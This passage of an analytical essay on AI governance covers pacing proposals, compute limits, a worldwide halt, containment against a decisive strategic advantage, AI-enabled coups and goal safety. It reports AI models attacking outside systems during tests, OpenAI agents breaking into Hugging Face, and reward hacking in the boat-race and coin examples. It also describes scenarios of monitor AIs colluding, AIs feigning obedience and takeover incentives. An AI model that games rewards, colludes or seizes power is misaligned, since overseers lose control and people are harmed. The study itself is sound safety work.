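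The weakness of company thresholds is that developers assess their own models. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

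Anthropic also found the incidents itself by searching its records. The first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. If the company had not looked, or had kept quiet, outsiders might never have known. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

### Licences and the power to block

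A *licence* requires a developer to get permission first, while a *power to block* lets the developer go ahead unless the government objects. Both can use the same tests, but unclear evidence is more likely to delay a launch under a licence than under a power to block.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something between the two. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block the deployment of a model that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he had broadened the proposal, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Agencies or licensed third parties would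 test the models, and outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees would check the companies' practices. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports these powers but expects many disputed decisions, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process can require officials to give reasons, but they would still lack a test that reliably detects a deceptive model. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models might behave as they did in the four incidents.

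*Limits on computing power* need less judgement, because an inspector can count chips more easily than assess a model's intentions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes large projects fairly visible. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models with particular capabilities.

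But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Suppose researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a company that stays within a limit of 10^26 operations can build what would have taken 8 × 10^26 at the start. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more small companies and universities.

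### Why restraint by most developers may not be enough

Restraint by most AI developers may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a single launch could cause one. By contrast, if nine out of ten car makers fit good brakes, most drivers are safer. An introductory essay by AI Safety Fundamentals explains why somebody might go ahead even if most developers hold back.

The simplest reason a developer might build or launch a dangerous system is misjudgment. The arguments that a system is dangerous may be complex and theoretical, and concern a kind of disaster that has never happened. A well-meaning developer can get them wrong, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them will.

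Another reason is that most of the cost of a catastrophe falls on other people. Suppose a launch would earn a company $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $1 trillion, ten times the gain. But if the company would bear only 1% of that damage, its own expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the gain, so the launch looks very profitable to the company.

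Competition makes this worse, especially if the first company to launch takes nearly all the profits. Companies that are behind would then have little to lose by cutting corners. Even a developer who cares only about safety can end up racing. For example, two companies might each think that its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 10% chance. If each expects the other to launch soon, each will conclude that it can halve the risk by launching first. At least one of them must be wrong about whose system is safer, and both would prefer that neither launched.

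These companies already believe in the danger, so telling them about it would achieve nothing. Each needs reliable evidence that the other is waiting, which is a strong argument for outside evaluators who could confirm that a competitor is keeping its promise. The essay also suggests commitments to share the profits of AI, which would make coming second less disastrous, and penalties for launches that put the world at risk.

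The number of developers able to launch an advanced system tends to grow quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model of unprecedented size, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of similar size. Within about another six months, roughly six developers had released models that large. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed much worse, so size may overstate how far their developers had caught up. An agreement among today's leading developers therefore has to include newcomers or keep them from getting the necessary chips and knowledge. A leader might instead use its own AI to block everyone else, but that would require the kind of power that containment is supposed to prevent.

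### How much time would a delay buy?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan to slow development without stopping it. The plan starts with outside evaluators in each company, continues with coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at global coordination.

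Amodei thought that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show deception and other dangerous behaviour, so he thinks even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The November essay proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

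Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much later AI would reach two milestones if companies observed these waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The group considers these median estimates highly uncertain. The figures for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

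The group estimates that the six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good deal of business in six weeks, but its researchers keep working, so progress hardly slows. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the model harder to steal, which an estimate of arrival dates doesn't measure.

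### The case for a halt

Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want much more restraint. They propose that governments first build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. At some point governments would use it to impose a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers could justify confidence that continuing was safe. This might take decades.

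Governments could build the Off Switch without agreeing that they will ever need a Halt. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and restrict frontier AI would also help against terrorism and international instability, so even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have reason to want it.

They compare this plan with three alternatives. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In another, governments leave companies mostly alone. In the last, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Their ratings of the risks are as follows:

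| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and the top row assumes the plan works. They acknowledge that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. Its "medium" rating in the last column is another reason for caution, because an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power.

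Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two is enough, American companies could perhaps slow down by that much without losing their lead. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, the lead is too short and the US needs an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei believes a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, but admits that staying in the lead also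 speeds up the field. Mowshowitz doubts that the practices are good enough to justify the extra speed.

### Secret projects, lost cures and protected incumbents

The usual objection to any such rule is that the least careful developers will ignore it or work in secret. In their 2017 paper, Barrett and Baum thought universal agreement unlikely and expected risky research to continue wherever there were no rules. They also considered covert action by security agencies, like the Stuxnet virus that reportedly attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Such action might slow a project for a while, but it could also make the project's leaders more determined and teach them to hide.

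A project that needs thousands of chips is harder to hide than a small laboratory. A secret project with fewer chips will also probably be slower, which gives everyone else more time. Neither advantage is permanent, because better methods could reduce the number of chips required. Restraint therefore works best as a way to gain time for other measures.

Delaying advanced AI could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 30 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay would save more lives than it loses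 if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.4 points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counts future generations, but people who think extinction is very unlikely would doubt that a year's delay could achieve even that.

Finally, rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a blog post by saanyaojha, compares Amodei's proposed tests to the approval of new aircraft, and notes that large laboratories can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators while small ones struggle to pay for them. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that benefit it. Drafters can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest training projects and having the government pay for the tests. Amodei also argues that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has complied with every AI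 law, which would at least stop established companies from using a licence as a defence in court.

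## Preventing a decisive strategic advantage

Some developers may launch dangerous systems despite every rule, and the consequences then depend on how much power those systems can gain. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough power to dominate the world. An AI with less power can do serious harm, but people can still notice, switch it off, and retrain or replace it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people found out and the company strengthened its defences. Finding out would not have helped if the agents had been able to take over the world.

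Containment lowers the chance that a launched AI gains this advantage, the second factor in the three-part formula.

### Why power needs separate work from goals

Limiting an AI's power also changes what it has reason to do. In a later series of essays on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue (seeking power that nobody intended it to have) with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on how much it wants the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, whether it objects to the steps involved, and how content it would be if it didn't go rogue.

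Suppose an AI values taking over the world at 100, continuing its ordinary work at 60, and getting caught at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. It will therefore try if it has overwhelming power, which puts its chance close to 100%, but will keep working if its chance is only 30%, even though its goals are just as bad.

The third factor in the formula applies only once the AI has a decisive advantage, when fear of failure no longer restrains it. Its objections to particular steps may not restrain it either, because it has so many routes to power that one will probably avoid whatever it dislikes. Its goals therefore have to be very good, whereas decent goals may be enough for a contained AI.

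Carlsmith thinks people working on alignment concentrate too much on two extremes: an AI that anyone could trust with unlimited power, and restrictions that would hold however bad the AI's motives were. Societies prevent most crime by both making it difficult and teaching children that it's wrong.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how likely success must be for an advantage to be "sufficient" for world domination. An AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world arguably doesn't have a decisive advantage, but no sensible regulator would accept that risk. Regulators can avoid this problem by aiming to prevent any substantial chance of domination.

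### What each kind of containment assumes

Barrett and Baum describe several ways to keep an AI from gaining the advantage, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Measure | How it would work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff limits | They keep an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence | Someone sets the limits before a fast takeoff, or notices a slow one in time |
| Confinement | Restrictions built into the AI limit its effect on the world | The restrictions hold against a more intelligent system, and its owners keep them in place |
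| Enforcement | Other AIs stop it from gaining the advantage | The enforcers are strong enough, willing, and already running |
| Stronger human capabilities | People keep up with the AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | Takeoff is slow, and the technology arrives before the seed AI |

*Takeoff limits* have to cover more than one model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what happened in the week after the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August. Computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Moving the work was reasonable if the danger came from Astra itself. But a company that wanted to slow self-improvement in general would have to limit its total computing power for AI research, or at least decide how researchers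 may use the computing power that a restriction frees up.

*Confinement* can be partial, as with an AI that only answers questions. Tighter confinement leaves a company with less to sell, so competition discourages confinement even where it's technically sound.

*Stronger human capabilities* help mainly in a slow takeoff, since in a fast one even enhanced people couldn't react in time. They may help more if the AI is improving its hardware rather than its software, because people could control its access to factories. But enhanced people might build a dangerous superintelligence themselves, and altering human nature raises moral problems. Of the four measures, this one looks the least likely to be ready in time.

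*Enforcement* is a kind of containment that keeps most AIs from gaining a decisive strategic advantage by letting one of them have it. Barrett and Baum write that the AIs with the advantage must be motivated and able to stop the others. They add that the first AI to gain the advantage may keep it, in which case its designers would have to build it as an enforcer from the start.

Anything the rest of society does to limit an AI's power also counts as containment, though Barrett and Baum don't include this among their interventions. Such measures may prove the most practical, since better security for banks and power grids is worth having even if no superintelligence ever appears. Carlsmith points out that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, weaker AIs will already have spent a lot of time improving cybersecurity and testing the systems that monitor their successors.

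### Is AI already improving itself?

Barrett and Baum's scenario assumes that an AI gains its power through repeated self-improvement. In 2016 they had to base this assumption on theory. By late 2026 AI companies were measuring how much of their own research is done by AI, and the results differ.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.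 They are confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speedup, and guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of it.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other developers. The estimate may not apply to messier work without clear answers. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

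Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

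In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The companies' other figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to a September report (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set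 the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Fully automating AI research is a further step. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, and OpenAI is aiming to have one by March 2028.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to how much AI is used. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and left the other 20% unchanged, research would go only five times faster, however many agents the company ran.

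Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much more productive researchers must become to double overall research progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the observed gain to be about fourfold, which puts Anthropic's requirement at roughly 40-fold, and argues that about fivefold would be enough. Someone who accepts the lower figure should expect a takeoff much sooner.

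Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Changes in method alone could therefore nearly double the pace of progress, which makes METR's guess of 80% important and hard to verify.

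### Does one doubling mean a takeoff?

To tell whether a takeoff has begun, we have to compare how long successive doublings of the pace take. A single doubling doesn't show whether they are getting faster or slower.

Suppose the pace of research doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years, and research ends up about a thousand times faster. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements run out, the same ten doublings take about 26 years, even though the first year looks the same in both cases.

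METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's finding is weaker evidence of continued acceleration than it sounds, because the obstacles OpenAI describes would become serious only after AI had taken over the easier work.

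The evidence makes Barrett and Baum's assumption more plausible than it was in 2016. So far, the evidence fits a soft takeoff, in which people can still intervene, better than a hard one. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### An advantage without self-improvement

An AI could also become dominant without improving itself. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) cites Kaj Sotala's suggestion that an AI would only need to be very good at designing weapons or planning military and political campaigns. An AI that belonged to a superpower would have a head start because it could use its owner's secret information, money and nuclear weapons. Even a narrow program for planning nuclear war might help a superpower find a way to strike without retaliation. A definition that covers only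 self-improving systems would leave out these cases.

A lead can become dangerous even if progress doesn't accelerate explosively. If every developer works twice as fast, a company that is six months ahead is ahead by what used to be a year's progress. That lead might be decisive if it includes a way to disable other countries' defences, but it wouldn't matter much if it only amounts to a better chatbot.

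Carlsmith considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage after a very fast takeoff, but thinks people may well be able to prevent this. Other powerful AIs will exist by then, some in the same company, and rival projects will be advancing too.

Carlsmith worries more about a weaker condition, the *global vulnerability condition*, because it looks much harder to avoid. In this condition, humanity keeps its power only because its AIs choose not to take it, or because people actively restrict them. No single AI has to be dominant. Several might act together, as when an AI assigned to monitor another approves behaviour it can see is dangerous. Or they might go rogue separately at about the same time, so that the AI people call on for help turns out to have gone rogue too.

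These scenarios need more to go wrong than the classic one does. All the relevant AIs must have bad goals, and to cooperate they must also be able to reach a bargain and prefer it to a bargain with people. A drafter can cover them by referring to "one or more AI systems, acting together or separately". (Catastrophes in which nobody ends up dominant are a different matter, and containment doesn't address them.)

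### When people hold the advantage

In Barrett and Baum's account, the AI holds the decisive strategic advantage. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the concern to small groups of people who might use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI did their jobs, a small group would not need their consent.

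Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, sets out the main routes:

- *Military coup.* A group subverts the AI systems of an existing army.
- *Self-built hard power.* A private group builds armed forces of its own and controls them with AI.
- *Autocratisation.* An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office.

Developers could also build secret loyalties into an AI, which would make any of these plots hard to detect.

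Safe goals, meaning goals that make an AI do what its owner wants, are no protection here and may make things worse, because an AI that obeys more reliably is more useful to someone planning a coup. Confinement doesn't help much either if the plotters control access to the AI. The measures that would help are mostly about people, such as requiring several officials to approve a change to a military AI, or letting outside experts test it for hidden loyalties.

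A dictator who used seemingly obedient AIs to take power could still lose it to them. If the AIs were strong enough to seize a country and then handed power to the person who asked for it, that would be some evidence that their designers had succeeded in making them obedient. But the dictator would have had to trust them with the army and couldn't easily use people to watch them, so an AI that was only pretending to obey would be in an excellent position to take over.

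Whether coups belong in the definition also depends on their scale. A coup in a medium-sized country would be a disaster for its people but wouldn't amount to world domination, while a coup in a superpower with a large lead in AI might. A definition of AI safety could therefore include preventing a decisive advantage for any AI system, or for any group of people that uses AI to escape every outside check. Governments may object to this definition because it would also apply to them.

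### Should one safe AI dominate the rest?

Most safety measures protect against one AI at a time. Turchin and colleagues call these *local* solutions and point out that a laboratory that perfects one does not make other laboratories' AIs safe. A *global* solution has to make every AI on Earth safe, including those built by people who don't care about safety. Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist.

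| Global solution | How it would keep dangerous AIs in check | Who would have a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody builds advanced AI | No AI, though a world authority strong enough to enforce the ban might |
| One AI | The first superintelligence prevents or limits all others | That AI, or whoever controls it |
| Many AIs | The AIs police one another | No single AI, if the balance lasts |
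| Humans inside AI | People merge with AI or form part of it | Possibly the enhanced people |

The second solution requires the advantage that containment is meant to prevent. Two researchers could apply for the same grant on "preventing a decisive strategic advantage", one to keep every AI weak enough to correct and the other to make sure that a safe AI becomes dominant first, and the second researcher's success would undo the first's work.

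The best argument for one dominant AI is that it would also deal with careless developers. Every other solution depends on people who may not cooperate. A project that was years ahead could also use some of that time to work on safety. Turchin and colleagues mention the Manhattan Project, whose scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and contrast it with the Soviet Union, which later exploded a bomb over its own troops. These examples are hand-picked, and the Manhattan Project didn't prevent anyone else from building the bomb. They also cite work by Bostrom and colleagues, which found that fewer competing teams meant less risk overall.

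The dominant AI might not need to be a superintelligence. Goertzel proposed an *AI Nanny*, a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. Its designers might be able to make self-improvement hard for the system, which would avoid an unpredictable takeoff.

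Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. The nanny would also have to gain its power somehow. If an AI built in the US shut down a project in China, China could treat this as an act of war. Turchin and colleagues warn that a country that expected such an AI could attack before it was finished, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Gaining this power peacefully would probably require something like a world government, which few countries would accept unless a smaller disaster had frightened them first.

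Relying on many AIs avoids depending on a single design. Turchin and colleagues compare such a network to an immune system, whose cells together can stop a single cancerous one. Different AIs would also have different goals, so a mistake in one wouldn't decide the whole future. But each additional AI is another chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of having catastrophic goals. With one dominant AI, the risk is 10%. With ten AIs, it depends on how often the others would stop one that went rogue:

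| Chance that the others stop a rogue AI | Risk with ten AIs |
|---|---|
| 80% | 18.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 95% | 4.9% |

The table assumes that each AI's goals are independent of the others'. If either all ten AIs shared the same flaw or none did, the risk would be 10% again, because no unflawed AI would be left to stop a flawed one. Carlsmith expects some correlation even between different companies' AIs, since their developers use similar methods. So having many AIs helps only if they are good at stopping one another and different enough not to fail together. One rogue AI might also release a virus before the rest could react.

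Another weakness of merging people with AI is what Bostrom calls a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside the combined system and no longer needs the people. Preventing this would take an AI police force, which raises again the choice between one enforcer and many.

Turchin and colleagues reject a ban as unethical and ineffective, though supporters of a worldwide halt dispute this. In 2019 they doubted that anyone could build a controllable, self-improving AI to run the world within a couple of decades. They preferred limited systems that might grow into a shared police force, such as collections of specialised AI services, organisations in which people and AI work together, and safety tools that companies could sell like antivirus software.

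For now, the case against building a single dominant AI looks stronger, mainly because any error in it would be permanent and the attempt to build it could start a war. That could change if someone else seemed close to launching a catastrophic AI and only a dominant AI could stop them. A funder can write a consistent programme without settling this question, but it needs to say whether it aims to prevent every decisive advantage or only unsafe ones. In the second case, a safe AI that took over the world would count as a success, and its developers would have to get its goals right before it gained power.

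## Designing safe goals

If an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, either because containment failed or because somebody wanted a safe AI to dominate the rest, what happens next depends on its goals. Barrett and Baum define goal safety as measures that developers build into an AI's software to give it goals under which it would not use this advantage to cause a major global catastrophe. These measures lower the last factor in the three-part formula.

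This standard is modest in that the AI can be unhelpful, mistaken about ethics, or obsessed with chess, as long as it doesn't cause a catastrophe. But it has to avoid causing one even when nobody could stop it, and nobody can safely test in advance whether it will.

### Goal safety and alignment

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend, which isn't the same thing. Suppose a general tells a perfectly aligned AI to exterminate the people of a neighbouring country, and it does. Alignment has succeeded and goal safety has failed. Now suppose an office assistant would rather play chess than do the filing, and skimps on the filing whenever it can, but cares more about not harming people than about either. It is misaligned, and a nuisance, but it could have enormous power without killing anyone. (If a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe,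 it would also have to give the power back.)

The difference between goal safety and alignment matters for grants. Teaching a model to refuse to help a user build a bioweapon is clearly goal safety work, but it is doubtful whether it counts as alignment, because it makes the model less obedient to that user. A method that makes an AI follow any owner more reliably is alignment work, but whether it prevents catastrophes depends on the owner.

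### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Sometimes people specify the wrong goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that an AI that scored well would also win. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Omohundro's resource-hoarding chess machine would result from the same kind of mistake, but it would have far more power. Barrett and Baum would call this kind of mistake a theory failure.

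Training can also produce a different goal from the one people specified. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran right.

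The coin example has no obvious place in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, whose implementation failures are things like coding errors and faulty hardware. The agent had no bug, and its reward was correct. This also makes the problem harder to catch than the boat's loophole, which a careful reviewer might have spotted by reading the scoring rules.

In 2016 researchers disagreed about how to avoid such failures. Some wanted developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that an AI's goals would stay the same as it improved itself. A proof could justify high confidence, though not certainty, but finding one might delay the launch. Others preferred to train the AI towards good goals as it developed, using rewards and punishments. This would allow an earlier launch but would work only in a soft takeoff, where the AI improves gradually. Critics replied that developers might wrongly conclude from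 training that the goals would remain safe outside the training environment. Companies have since relied almost entirely on training, so this objection now applies to nearly every frontier model.

### Could an AI arrive at safe goals by itself?

In Barrett and Baum's tree, but not in their definition, a catastrophe also requires that the AI doesn't correct its own goals and that nothing deters it.

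Optimists about self-correction use game theory to argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI might learn that cooperation is in its interest. Suppose two traders do $20 worth of mutually profitable business every week, and one could cheat the other out of $100. Cheating loses money if the relationship would otherwise last more than five weeks, so a clever trader stays honest.

But the trader stays honest because anyone they cheat can stop trading with them. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could take over the other trader's shop, so the argument is weakest in the one situation where goal safety has to work.

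A slow takeoff could still help indirectly, because an AI might develop cooperative goals while it still needed people and keep them after it no longer did. Bostrom claims that AIs will protect whatever goals they have, and uses this to argue against expecting them to correct their own goals. That tendency would help us if the goals were cooperative, but it would preserve bad goals just as firmly.

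A superintelligence could know what is right without caring about it, just as a successful con man understands very well what his victims want without caring whether they get it. So even if ethics has right answers and a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding them, as others argue, it might not act on them.

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so neither side has much evidence. A funder can reasonably support research on whether goals tend to improve with intelligence, but assuming that they do would be reckless, because anyone who is wrong finds out after the AI has gained power.

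### Could anyone deter it?

Some arithmetic supports Bostrom's view that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and its ordinary work at 60. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, any punishment for failure that the AI values below +20 will deter it. At 95%, the punishment has to be worse than −700. At 99.9%, it has to be worse than −39,900, about 400 times as bad as the takeover would be good. Threats that severe are hard to devise, and harder to make credible to an AI that expects to be in charge.

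An AI that force could not deter might still hold back if it were unsure whether a takeover would succeed. It could have the advantage but doubt it, or suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test. This uncertainty would last only until the AI worked out the truth, and people would have to keep real opportunities indistinguishable from fake ones, so it looks more useful for delaying a takeover than for preventing one.

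Deterrence works much better before the AI gains the advantage. At that stage it belongs with containment, because a credible threat of getting caught helps keep an AI from trying.

### How much of the alignment problem has to be solved?

Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved only if people build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control of them, and gain the main benefits these agents offer. He distinguishes this from two lesser achievements, avoiding the problem and handling it.

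| Achievement | Do people build superintelligent agents? | What happens to the benefits? | Does it prevent an AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | People may get many of them from safer kinds of AI, or miss out | Yes, while it lasts |
| Handling it | Yes | People may miss out, for example by keeping the AI locked up | Yes |
| Solving it | Yes | People get the main ones, partly from these agents | Yes |

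A catastrophe-based definition of AI safety requires only that people avoid or handle the catastrophic risk. An AI that sits in a sealed room and never does anything useful counts as safe. So does one that does its work badly, unless that work is something like monitoring other AIs, where doing it badly could let a dangerous one through.

Avoiding superintelligence or keeping it locked up may only work temporarily. Humanity is avoiding the problem now only because nobody has built a superintelligence, and continuing to avoid it would mean preventing anyone from ever building one. A company that keeps its AI locked up while its competitors get rich may not do so for long. A funder who wants a lasting reduction in risk therefore has some reason to pay for work on gaining the benefits of superintelligence too.

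In another respect, the definition requires more than Carlsmith's solution. He is concerned with takeovers that flagrantly violate what the designers and users want. The general's obedient AI poses no such problem, so a catastrophe could still happen even if someone solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense.

Carlsmith's solution also doesn't require an AI to share our values. Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment. One is to build a ruler that wants exactly what humanity would want after long reflection, so that nobody would need to stop it. The other is to build a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its goals. Carlsmith considers it extremely risky to let an AI take over in the hope that it will rule well, and would do it only as a last resort. He also points out that these aren't the only possibilities, since most people don't share your exact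 values and would resist having their own rewritten, but aren't trying to take over the world.

### Where goals and power meet

Few goals are dangerous at every level of power. Carlsmith lists three sets of conditions that an AI has to meet before it would seek power in the usual disaster scenario:

| Conditions | What the AI must be like | Example of an AI that fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers seeking power as an option | A translation program that doesn't plan |
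| Motivation | It cares about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it | An assistant that cares only about the next ten minutes |
| Incentive | It prefers seeking power to its best alternative, all things considered | An AI that would like more power but expects to get caught |

He thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, because these make an agent useful. An AI that can run a company for five years has to plan and aim for particular outcomes. Long-term goals can also arise by accident. For instance, developers might train an AI to be "harmless" and get one that aims to minimise harm in the distant future, which gives it a reason to seek lasting control.

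The faster an AI could gain power, the less it has to care about the future to have a reason to try. An AI that cares only about this week has no reason to start a takeover that would take ten years, but it might start one that would take an afternoon. A goal that was safe in last year's model can therefore be dangerous in a more capable one, so the safety of an AI's goals needs to be reassessed for each new model.

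Carlsmith illustrates incentives with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and break the law, and she would spend her life on the run even if she succeeded. Her employer can make theft less likely by improving security, paying her better, or hiring someone who hates stealing in the first place. Carlsmith calls changes to what an agent can do *option control* and changes to what it wants *motivation control*, and most employers use some of each.

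A decisive advantage removes most of the first kind, and a slight preference for having the money would then be enough. Goals that kept her honest for 20 years might not keep her honest in that position. A good record at low power is therefore weak evidence about the last factor in the formula.

### Models that learn to please the grader

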